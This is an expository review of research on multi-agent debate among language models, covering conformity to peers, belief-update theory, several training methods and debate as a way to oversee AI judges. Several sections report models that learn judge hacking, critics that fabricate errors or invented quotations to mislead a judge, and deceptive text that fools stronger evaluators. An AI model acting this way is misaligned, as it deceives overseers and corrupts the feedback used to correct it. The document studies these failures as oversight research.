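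In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), peers gave only the letter of an answer, with no explanation. A unanimous wrong group misled models far more than a unanimous right group helped them. When the group was divided, labeling one peer an authority raised harmful revisions from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial ones from 32.7% to 30.4%.

### Why debate can leave average belief unchanged

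If both good and bad reasons can change a model's mind, discussion may not improve its answers on average. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) analyses a simple case in which it doesn't. In the paper's mathematical model, each participant keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, which is also the chance that it gives that answer. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for every participant it saw give that answer, including itself.

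Suppose three copies of a model each start with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so each has a belief of 2/3 in the right answer. They all answer, and each copy adds all three answers to its counts. On average, two of the three answers will be right, which brings the counts to 4 and 2 and leaves the belief at 4/6, or 2/3.

Individual debates do change beliefs. There are four possible outcomes:

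| Right answers among the three | Chance | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is exactly 2/3. In general, if a participant with a total count of S and a belief of p reads n answers from others with the same belief, its expected belief afterwards is (Sp + np)/(S + n), which equals p. The belief can go up or down, but its expected next value is its current one. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

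The same table shows why a vote can be more accurate before a debate than after it. Before the debate, at least two of the three copies are right with probability 20/27, or 74.1%. Afterwards, each copy is as accurate as before, but the copies tend to be wrong together because they share whatever belief the first round produced. Averaging the chance of a right majority across the rows gives 72.4%.

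The theorem requires a participant's belief to equal the average belief of those it listens to. If a model whose belief is 2/3 (counts of 2 and 1) hears from three peers at 1/3, its expected counts become 3 and 3, and its belief falls to 1/2. Listening to peers in a mixed group helps weak models and hurts strong ones. Choi and colleagues extend the result to such groups by showing that a suitable measure of the whole group's belief stays constant.

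Their experiments used five copies of a model on seven tests, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and common sense. The figures are average accuracies.

| Model | One copy | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the advantage of voting over two rounds of debate comes entirely from the arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still leads by about 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded. The copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts, although accuracy could have risen on some questions and fallen on others.

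Choi and colleagues tested how much a bias towards the truth could add by stopping each copy of the model from changing its answer once it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy rose from about 71% to 83%. This method requires the answer key, so the result is an upper limit. In two practical substitutes, copies kept or sometimes adopted the majority's answer. These reached between 75% and 76% after five rounds, which was better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

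### Giving confident answers more weight

Belief in the right answer would rise on average if right answers counted for more than wrong ones. The debate has no answer key, but the confidence attached to an answer may indicate whether it is right. In the example, suppose right answers come with more confidence and add 1.5 to the count, while wrong ones add 1. Two right answers and one wrong one then bring the counts to 5 and 2, a belief of 0.714. Averaged over all four outcomes, the expected belief is 0.706, up from 0.67. If wrong answers added 1.5 and right ones added 1, the expected belief would fall to about 0.63.

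Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that expected belief rises whenever more confident answers are more often right. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers trained theirs to state a confidence w between 0 and 1 (on a scale of 0 to 10 in the text). Apart from scaling, the reward is log w for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time gets −0.61 on average if it states 0.7, but −0.93 if it states 0.95. A second part of the reward depends on whether the model answers correctly after reading its peers' answers and confidence, which teaches it to use those confidence values.

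The table gives accuracy on four of the tests. "Trained debate" means the models had similar training and varied starting answers, but no reward for confidence.

| Model and test | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Trained debate | Trained debate with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 90.8% | 84.7% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 76.4% | 72.7% | 75.2% | 76.9% |
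| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 33.5% | 33.9% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88.0% | 88.2% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.0% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 71.1% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.2% | 80.2% | 83.2% | 85.4% |

Comparing the last two columns best isolates the effect of confidence. Across the eight reported scores, the difference averages 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. The lead over plain voting is harder to interpret because the voters had none of this training.

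Zhu and colleagues got varied starting answers by sampling ten and keeping the five that differed most from one another. This raised the chance that at least one was right from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Most of that increase probably comes from drawing ten samples instead of five. Variety alone barely correlated with the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). They also found that debate helps more on hard tests, which they attribute to the greater variety of answers there. The formula for the change in accuracy suggests it helps more simply because, when p is low, there are more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to spoil.

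Real models break the assumptions behind these theorems. Zhu and colleagues point out that the order in which a model reads its peers' answers can affect their influence, and that a model may correct itself by thinking again, which simple counting leaves out. Counting also treats each answer as fresh evidence, although copies of one model share many of their mistakes. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes the constant-belief result as complementary to a second theory, which assumes that at least one participant starts with the right answer, although the two appear to conflict. The constant-belief theorem is best treated as a baseline for what to expect if models only count answers, which experiments can use to test whether real models do better or worse.

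### Debates that make models worse

If expected belief stayed constant during discussion, models would switch from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found more switches from right to wrong. Groups of three, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, discussed 100 questions from each test for two rounds. Accuracy was measured by the group's majority vote before and after discussion, averaged over five runs.

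| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

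Of the ten groups tested, all lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but the largest losses are not. Losses may have been less common on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, because a model can check a peer's working line by line, whereas a common-sense question often has no calculation to check.

Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when none of their peers agreed with them. In several groups, models that had kept their right answers in the first round gave them up in the second, after hearing the same disagreement again. Repeating an objection adds little evidence, so this looks more like a response to pressure than to reasons.

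Wynn and colleagues then tried to give the models an incentive to answer correctly. A new prompt told each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. The idea came from surveys in which small payments made people's answers to political questions less partisan. The prompt didn't help the models, which changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

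One explanation is that the prompt was an instruction rather than a reward, since it didn't change the models' weights and no payoff followed. Another is that an incentive can only help a model that already has some idea which answer is right. Survey respondents may know the facts and choose to express loyalty, but a model that can't tell a sound argument from a flawed one has no better answer to give. Both the ordinary prompt and the new one also asked for an "updated answer", which may have suggested that the first answer needed changing.

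### Training a model to settle its own disagreements

Training can supply the real reward that the prompt only described. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, begin by adding a term to the counting model. After reading its peers, a participant also examines their arguments and adds some weight of its own, which the researchers call its private critique. If this critique adds a total weight of m and gives the right answer an average of r, the expected belief changes by

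(r − mp) / (old total + m + number of answers read)

when each peer's answer counts as 1. In the earlier example, let the critique add a weight of 1, of which 0.9 goes to the right answer. The expected belief rises by (0.9 − 0.67)/(3 + 1 + 3), or 0.033, to 0.70. Another round with an equally good critique brings it only to about 0.72, because the larger total makes each new contribution matter less. Meanwhile, the participants' answers become more alike. In the paper's bound on voting errors, five voters whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent voters. This could explain why debates often improve accuracy at first and reduce it later.

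The theory says what training has to achieve but doesn't prove that any method will achieve it. The proposed method, self-debate reinforcement learning (SDRL), has four steps:

1. The model answers a mathematics problem eight times, and a program checks the answers.
2. The program picks one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and puts them in random order.
3. The model reads the first as its own earlier response and the second as another agent's. A prompt asks it to find where they conflict, examine the disputed steps, and either switch or defend its answer.
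4. It writes several new responses, and each earns +1 if correct and −1 if not. Training uses both the original responses and the new ones.

When one response is right and the other wrong, a model that always defended "its own" answer would be right half the time, because the order is random. The same is true of a model that always switched. To do better, a model has to judge the two arguments.

The table compares SDRL with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. Each score is an average over four mathematics tests, and each debate has five copies of the model and one round of discussion.

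| Model | Training | One copy | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 30.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SDRL | 32.3% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Ordinary | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | SDRL | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Ordinary | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SDRL | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

The changes in individual answers are more informative than the scores. For Qwen3-4B-Base, SDRL reduced right-to-wrong changes from 3.3% to 2.2% and increased wrong-to-right changes from 5.3% to 9.4%. If the model had simply become more or less likely to change its answers, both figures would have moved in the same direction. This is good evidence that SDRL taught the model to tell better arguments from worse ones, at least in mathematics.

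SDRL also updates the model more often than ordinary training, so Liu and colleagues tested a shorter version that used less compute than ordinary training. Debate still raised the accuracy of the 4B model's vote by 4.0 points, compared with 0.1 after ordinary training. But accuracy before debate was 51.8%, a point lower than after ordinary training. So the improvement in debating doesn't depend on extra compute, but the improvement in answers before debate may.

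Bad arguments could still mislead the model after SDRL. On MATH500, the easiest of the four tests, debate lowered the accuracy of the trained 4B model's vote from 87.0% to 85.9%. One problem asked for a simplified form of (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which is 2k + 2. One of the five copies simplified it correctly, but then unnecessarily found the coefficient of k and gave 2 as its final answer. After discussion, more copies gave the wrong answer. Wrong first responses on this test averaged about 7,100 tokens and right ones about 2,200, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the long wrong responses dominate what the copies read. On four tests outside mathematics, debate raised the average score by 0.2 points after SDRL and lowered it by 1.2 after ordinary training, so most of the skill gained from SDRL seems limited to problems like those in the training set.

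### Rewarding a critic where its peers fail

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, give the two sides of the exchange to separately trained models. Three authors answer a mathematics problem, and three critics read all the answers and write their own. The measure of success is the critics' accuracy. Leaving aside a small bonus for brevity, a critic's advantage is

2 × [(1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0) − the share of authors who are right]

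If all three authors are wrong, a critic that finds the right answer gets +2 and one that doesn't gets 0. If all three are right, a critic that agrees gets 0 and one that switches to a wrong answer gets −2. This scoring is meant to give no credit for repeating a correct consensus.

However, the amount subtracted is constant for a given problem and set of authors' answers. Like the two Critique-RL rewards that differed only by a constant, this rule and a plain reward for correctness favour the same answers, so any benefit has to come from less noisy updates.

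The results are consistent with a small effect. All the models started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With the untrained model in all six roles, the critics averaged 39.9% on five tests, and MADA-RL raised this to 41.9%. Critics trained with the standard GRPO advantage reached 41.1%, which is 0.8 points below MADA-RL, but that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.095). The trained authors scored 36.7% alone, barely above the original model's 36.1%, so nearly all the benefit depends on the discussion.

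Pulici and colleagues rely more on another measure, the share of questions on which the critics corrected the authors' consensus. It was 19.6% for MADA-RL, the highest of any model tested, and 18.5% for the untrained model. But Open-RS2, another model built on the same base, reached 19.3% even though its overall accuracy was slightly below the untrained model's. A critic can score higher on this measure just by changing more answers, because the measure doesn't count the right answers that critics make wrong. The two-point rise in accuracy is better evidence that MADA-RL's critics did more good than harm.

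### Helpful and misleading critics

A more direct way to teach a model to tell valid critiques from invalid ones is to make some of them false. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Critic-Discernment Game, in which an author model first solves a mathematics problem. If the solution is wrong, a helpful critic points out the error without correcting it. If the solution is right, a misleading critic invents an error. The author model isn't told which critic it faces and must decide whether to revise.

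The author wins if its final answer is right, and earns a bonus if its first answer was right too. The helpful critic wins when the author corrects a mistake, and the misleading critic wins when the author abandons a correct solution. After each round of play, all three train on their successful attempts. The author's training set contains 10,000 examples each of answering correctly at first, resisting misleading criticism and correcting a mistake, so neither holding firm nor giving way dominates the data.

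The researchers then tested Llama-3.1-8B without either critic, telling it to check its own work step by step. Versions with and without the game first received the same short training in self-correction. Without the game, checking lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on GSM8K and raised it by 1.0 on MATH500. With the game, checking raised accuracy by 0.7 and 1.4 points, respectively. On GSM8K, the game made the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mostly by more than halving the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones. The rate of successful corrections barely changed.

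First answers improved slightly, from 85.3% to 86.8% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 51.7% on MATH500. Training on the model's own correct solutions did about as well on those tests, with 87.2% and 50.8%. The game's clearest benefit was in finding errors. The model's accuracy at classifying a particular step in a MATH500 solution as correct or incorrect rose from 55.4% to 67.5%.

Removing either critic shows why both matter. After playing with only the misleading critic, the model lost 3.0 points on MATH500 when it checked its work, compared with 0.5 after playing with only the helpful one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model with one kind of critic learns either to depend on it or to disregard it. The results on GSM8K are less clear, since both single-critic versions lost slightly less than the model that hadn't played.

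Critics in this game deliberately fabricate their critiques of right answers and try to help only when the answer is wrong, so an author could learn to recognise the style of a fabrication instead of checking the mathematics. The author also improved at self-checking, where there is no critic's style to recognise, which suggests it learned more than this shortcut. But the game never includes a well-meaning critic who is mistaken, which is probably the most common source of bad critiques in practice.

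### Discrimination or stubbornness

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to resist persuasion towards wrong answers, to accept persuasion towards right ones, or to do both. Training only to resist made models better at keeping right answers but destroyed their ability to accept corrections, and training only to accept had roughly the reverse effect. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy on a test with equal numbers of cases where the model should resist and where it should accept. It also made teams of a strong and a weak model more consistent, whereas without it a team's accuracy depended heavily on which model answered first.

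Later work suggests that many remedies are still subject to this trade-off. The 23-model study found that fixes for conformity lie on a single curve, so the better a model resists wrong peers, the less receptive it is to right ones. *Resist, Update, Reject* found the same trade-off in ordinary preference training, probably because the training pairs rewarded models for resisting bare assertions and accepting messages that gave reasons, whether or not the source was reliable. A model can satisfy such pairs by looking for anything that resembles a reason, and the experiments with invalid reasoning show how easily that can mislead it. The original model had some ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, but lost it during this training.

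SDRL and the Critic-Discernment Game avoid part of this problem because their reward depends on the final answer, and because a model can often redo the mathematics to see who is right. When it can't check an argument, as with a judge who has to rely on a critic's summary, it needs to weigh the source's reliability against its own belief. Suppose a question has two options, and a model with a belief of 0.7 in its answer meets a source that disagrees. If the source is independent and right 90% of the time, the model's belief should fall to

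(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21

and it should switch. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the belief should fall to 0.61, and the model should keep its answer with less confidence. With two options, the rule is to switch exactly when the source's reliability exceeds the model's belief in its own answer. *Resist, Update, Reject* trains a switch of this kind, which depends on both quantities, and reports that it comes close to the ideal calculation but errs slightly on the side of caution.

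## What happens when the critic is trained to win against the author?

In debate training, the critic gets a higher reward when a judge decides that the author's answer is wrong, regardless of whether the critic's comments are true or help the author. The author model writes a solution, the critic argues against it, and the judge, usually a weaker model with fixed weights, gives the verdict that sets both rewards. After training, developers skip the debate and use the author's first answer.

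Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdicts supply the reward.) Their judge votes eight times on each debate. If six votes favour the author, the author gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The two rewards always add to 1, so each side can gain only at the other's expense.

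Suppose the author solves 3(x − 2) = 12 and answers x = 14/3. A critic that substitutes this answer and gets 8 instead of 12 might win all eight of the judge's votes. If the author answers 6, a critic that admits the answer is right will probably earn nothing, while one that invents an objection and fools the judge in two votes earns 0.25. So the reward encourages the critic to expose real errors, but also to mislead the judge about right answers.

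### Judges that a single model can fool

Without a critic, an author trained on a judge's verdicts can raise its reward by solving more problems or by judge hacking. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, rewarding them with word-based measures of what judges look for that take little compute. On a medical test, one group of trained models averaged 21% accuracy, down from 51% before training. A judge without the right answers would still have rated much of their text as highly faithful to the documents.

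A better judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, then used the small judges' scores to train author models. When the small judges scored answers directly, the stronger judge soon began to give the author models lower scores. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the author models earned high scores from the stronger judge too, but by learning to write text that deceived it. That text also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred a trained Llama-3.1-8B to the much more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

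### The first gains from an opponent

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives early evidence that an opponent can help the judge. Two copies of Llama-3-8B argued for different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages of the story the debaters quoted. The debaters trained with a version of DPO that favoured speeches that raised the judge's confidence in their side. As they improved, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. It didn't rise when a single model, called a consultant, learned to argue for an assigned answer with no opponent.

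Most of the benefit of debate came from showing the judge both sides, and the debaters' replies to each other added little. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read two consultants' cases for opposite answers side by side, and 77% with debaters who could reply to each other.

Training with an opponent did make arguments more informative. After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. Their success with the trained judge also correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with their success with an untrained GPT-4o. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned quirks of one judge. But each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

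### Training an author against a critic

Kenton and colleagues let the author choose its own answer. They trained on half of a set of competition problems similar to those in the AIME exams and tested on the other half. They used the known answers to measure accuracy, but not to set the debate rewards. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the test problems by itself. A single model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash played both author and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The author started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it. Both roles could reason privately at length, but the judge and the other player saw only the final text.

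For each training problem, a program randomly chose whether to train the author or the critic. To train the critic, it sampled several critiques of one solution. To train the author, it sampled several solutions and one critique of each. The model therefore learned from several attempts at the same step, and about half of each batch trained the author.

To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues measured how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

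(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10)/2,100, or 0.52. If the author learns to make wrong answers more convincing and the judge accepts 25 of them, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.85 while the coefficient falls to 0.03.

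Kenton and colleagues found that without a critic, the author's reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less, and accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on test problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
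| Judge, with debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on known answers. Using unrounded figures, this is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

The percentage depends heavily on the result for known answers, which comes from a single run. If that run had peaked at 75.9%, the lower end of its interval, debate would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

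A gain of two points is small. The lasting accuracy matters more, because a developer needs known answers to stop training at the peak, and the tasks that debate is meant for don't have them. However, debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the author and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable.

In one problem from the runs without a critic, the judge accepted a wrong answer that a critic could have refuted by pointing out one assumption. A boss gives a secretary nine letters in order during the day, placing each on top of a pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The author reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or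 not, which gives 2⁷ = 128. This assumes that letter 9 is always the first letter typed after lunch, but the secretary may have typed it already, or may type it after some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9 instead of one, and the total is 704.

In one of the debates, a critic did find an error of this kind. The author had to find three positive numbers that were the roots of a cubic equation, but chose a case where the equation has only one real root. The critic explained this in a short paragraph, and the judge rejected the answer.

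Without a critic, the author learned to rely on authoritative language and on comments aimed at the evaluation instead of the problem. One such habit appeared in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting the judge spreads easily because its weaknesses are much the same across questions, while a mathematical skill helps with only some of them. In support of this, rewards earned from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards earned from known answers.

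### Weaker judges and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve most problems itself, so it depended more on what the other models wrote. Training without a critic now failed sooner. A single critique helped, and letting the author reply to it helped more. With the reply, final accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with one critique. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts stayed reliable without it.

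In the transcripts from these runs, the weakened judge was easily swayed, and critics often invented quotations from the author's solution or falsely accused it of misreading the problem. Authors responded with accusations too. But the judge focused more on the mathematics when it could read the author's reply, and the author's first answers improved. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that even without training, debate can help a weak judge if the critic is better at spotting errors and the judge checks the critic's claims.

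### Incentives beat instructions

The usual prompt told the critic to be impartial, confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. A second prompt told it to give the strongest evidence against the author. The reward mattered more than the prompt, since under both prompts the critic ended up raising the same mixture of real errors, skipped steps and quibbles about the wording of the problem.

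In one test, Kenton and colleagues prompted the author to give a convincing but wrong answer. Accuracy started very low, then rose to about the same peak as with the normal prompt, because solving the problem was the easier way to earn votes. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to argue for whichever verdict was false. The author still reached about the same peak accuracy, although the judge made more mistakes. These are mild tests, since a model told to mislead can stop more easily than one that learned to mislead in training.

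Training an honest critic to convince the judge proved difficult. In a separate experiment with a fixed author, the critic learned reasonably well when it was rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right. It improved only slowly when it was instead rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

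### When the critic wins too often

The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to the author's solution, while the author has to prepare for any attack. In early experiments without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. All three limits worked, but critics became more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated. A limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error in full.

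Kenton and colleagues compare their study with a concurrent experiment that had a different outcome. The experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B as author and critic on easier competition problems, with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B as judge. The author's accuracy rose, and debate did better than training without a critic, though each method was run only once. But the judge also rejected more and more correct solutions, and critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to approve the solution at first, then attack it in the final turn, when the author could no longer reply. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself was the judge, the same problem developed more slowly, and debate had no clear advantage in accuracy.

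An author can improve while its judge gets worse, because the author needs only for right answers to earn more reward than wrong ones. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A right answer then earns a − b more on average. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the difference is 0.6. If harsh critiques lower a to 0.3 and b to 0.05, the judge rejects most right answers, but the difference is still 0.25, so the author gets a weaker signal that still favors right answers.

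If the critic wins every debate, a and b are both 0, so every solution gets the same reward and the author learns nothing. That explains why accuracy would stop rising, but not why it collapsed in the DeepMind runs without a length limit. The shared weights may have kept changing to suit the critic's role after the author's role stopped receiving a useful signal.

### Does the critic need to keep learning?

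Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, studied debate without training any model. It used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many outputs and the program favours those that score best. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then read the exchange and estimated the chance that each solution was right.

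The strength of selection can be varied without writing anything new. If the program draws n solutions at random from a pool of N and keeps the best, the solution ranked i from the bottom wins with probability

(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the best one is chosen 2% of the time when n is 1 and about 18% of the time when n is 10. Raising n therefore simulates an author that has learned to please the judge. A similar calculation can give more weight to critiques that lower the author's score.

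On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, stronger selection without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on any of the three tests (programming, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and formal proofs), so an ordinary critic seemed to do about as well as one chosen to win. Letting the author reply raised accuracy on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Giving the author more room to think, without a debate, raised accuracy on all three. Debate did better than extra thinking on programming and the puzzles, but worse on proofs.

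In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, by contrast, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. The two results are compatible because selection works on each question separately, so an author can't discover a trick on one question and use it on the next. An author trained for thousands of steps can reuse its tricks, and a fixed critic can't adapt to them. The selection experiment also covered only 28 questions and was too noisy to detect small benefits from a better critic. Its critics couldn't reason privately, so they often listed several false errors before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

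### Checking the critic's claim

A critic can't win by style if a program checks what it claims. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one specific fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a computer program fails, and an outside checker tests the claim. If the fault is real, the critic gets 1 and the author 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed. In the algebra example, a program could substitute x = 14/3 into the equation to check the claim that it fails, without knowing that the answer is 6.

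The method suits tasks with many separate requirements. A biography is fully correct only if its least reliable fact is correct, so in principle it is enough to check that one fact, but real critics don't always find it. If a critic picks out a real error with probability d, a flawed biography gets an average reward of 1 − d and a flawless one gets 1. At d = 0.4, fixing the last error raises the average reward by 0.4, and the gain grows as the critic gets better at finding errors.

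Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, and the checker used Wikipedia as its reference. They compared RLAC with training on a learned scorer and with a method that checks every fact.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Learned scorer | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
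| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC made slightly fewer errors than full checking while using less than a fifth as many checks. The gains in programming were modest. Using 2,000 problems, RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 55.1% to 56.6%, while a method that ran the existing tests on about 22,000 problems reached 55.9%.

The checker is essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the smaller Qwen3-4B got 60.7% of its facts right, slightly worse than the 61.9% it scored before training. The case for training the critic is more mixed. Qwen3-4B got 82.5% of its facts right with a fixed critic and 81.7% with a trained one, but it reached the higher figure by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. In programming, the fixed critic's success rate at finding real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the author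 adapted, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. The final scores on HumanEval, a standard programming test, were 92.1% with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

RLAC gives the critic 0 for every false accusation, however forcefully worded. In ordinary debate, by contrast, a critic facing a correct answer can earn votes only by misleading the judge. RLAC's drawback is that someone has to supply a checker for each kind of claim, and no program can determine whether an essay's argument is fair.

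### Breaking an argument into parts

Some arguments are too long to check directly but consist of smaller claims that a judge could check. A dishonest model could hide an error in a part that nobody has the time or ability to examine. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, is meant to prevent this. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks the claim whose estimate appears most wrong to it and splits that one further, until a claim is simple enough to check. In theory, this rewards honest provers and penalizes dishonest ones if the estimator's probabilities are accurate and the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in them.

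In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on questions about long stories. The estimator's penalty was (y − p)², where p is the probability it gives that a claim is true, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25. Most tests used a model with one billion parameters, and the others used models with three and eight billion. Other language models checked the final claims.

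Neither side learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its penalty fluctuated without a clear downward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator rated every claim close to 0.5 even though it had access to the story.

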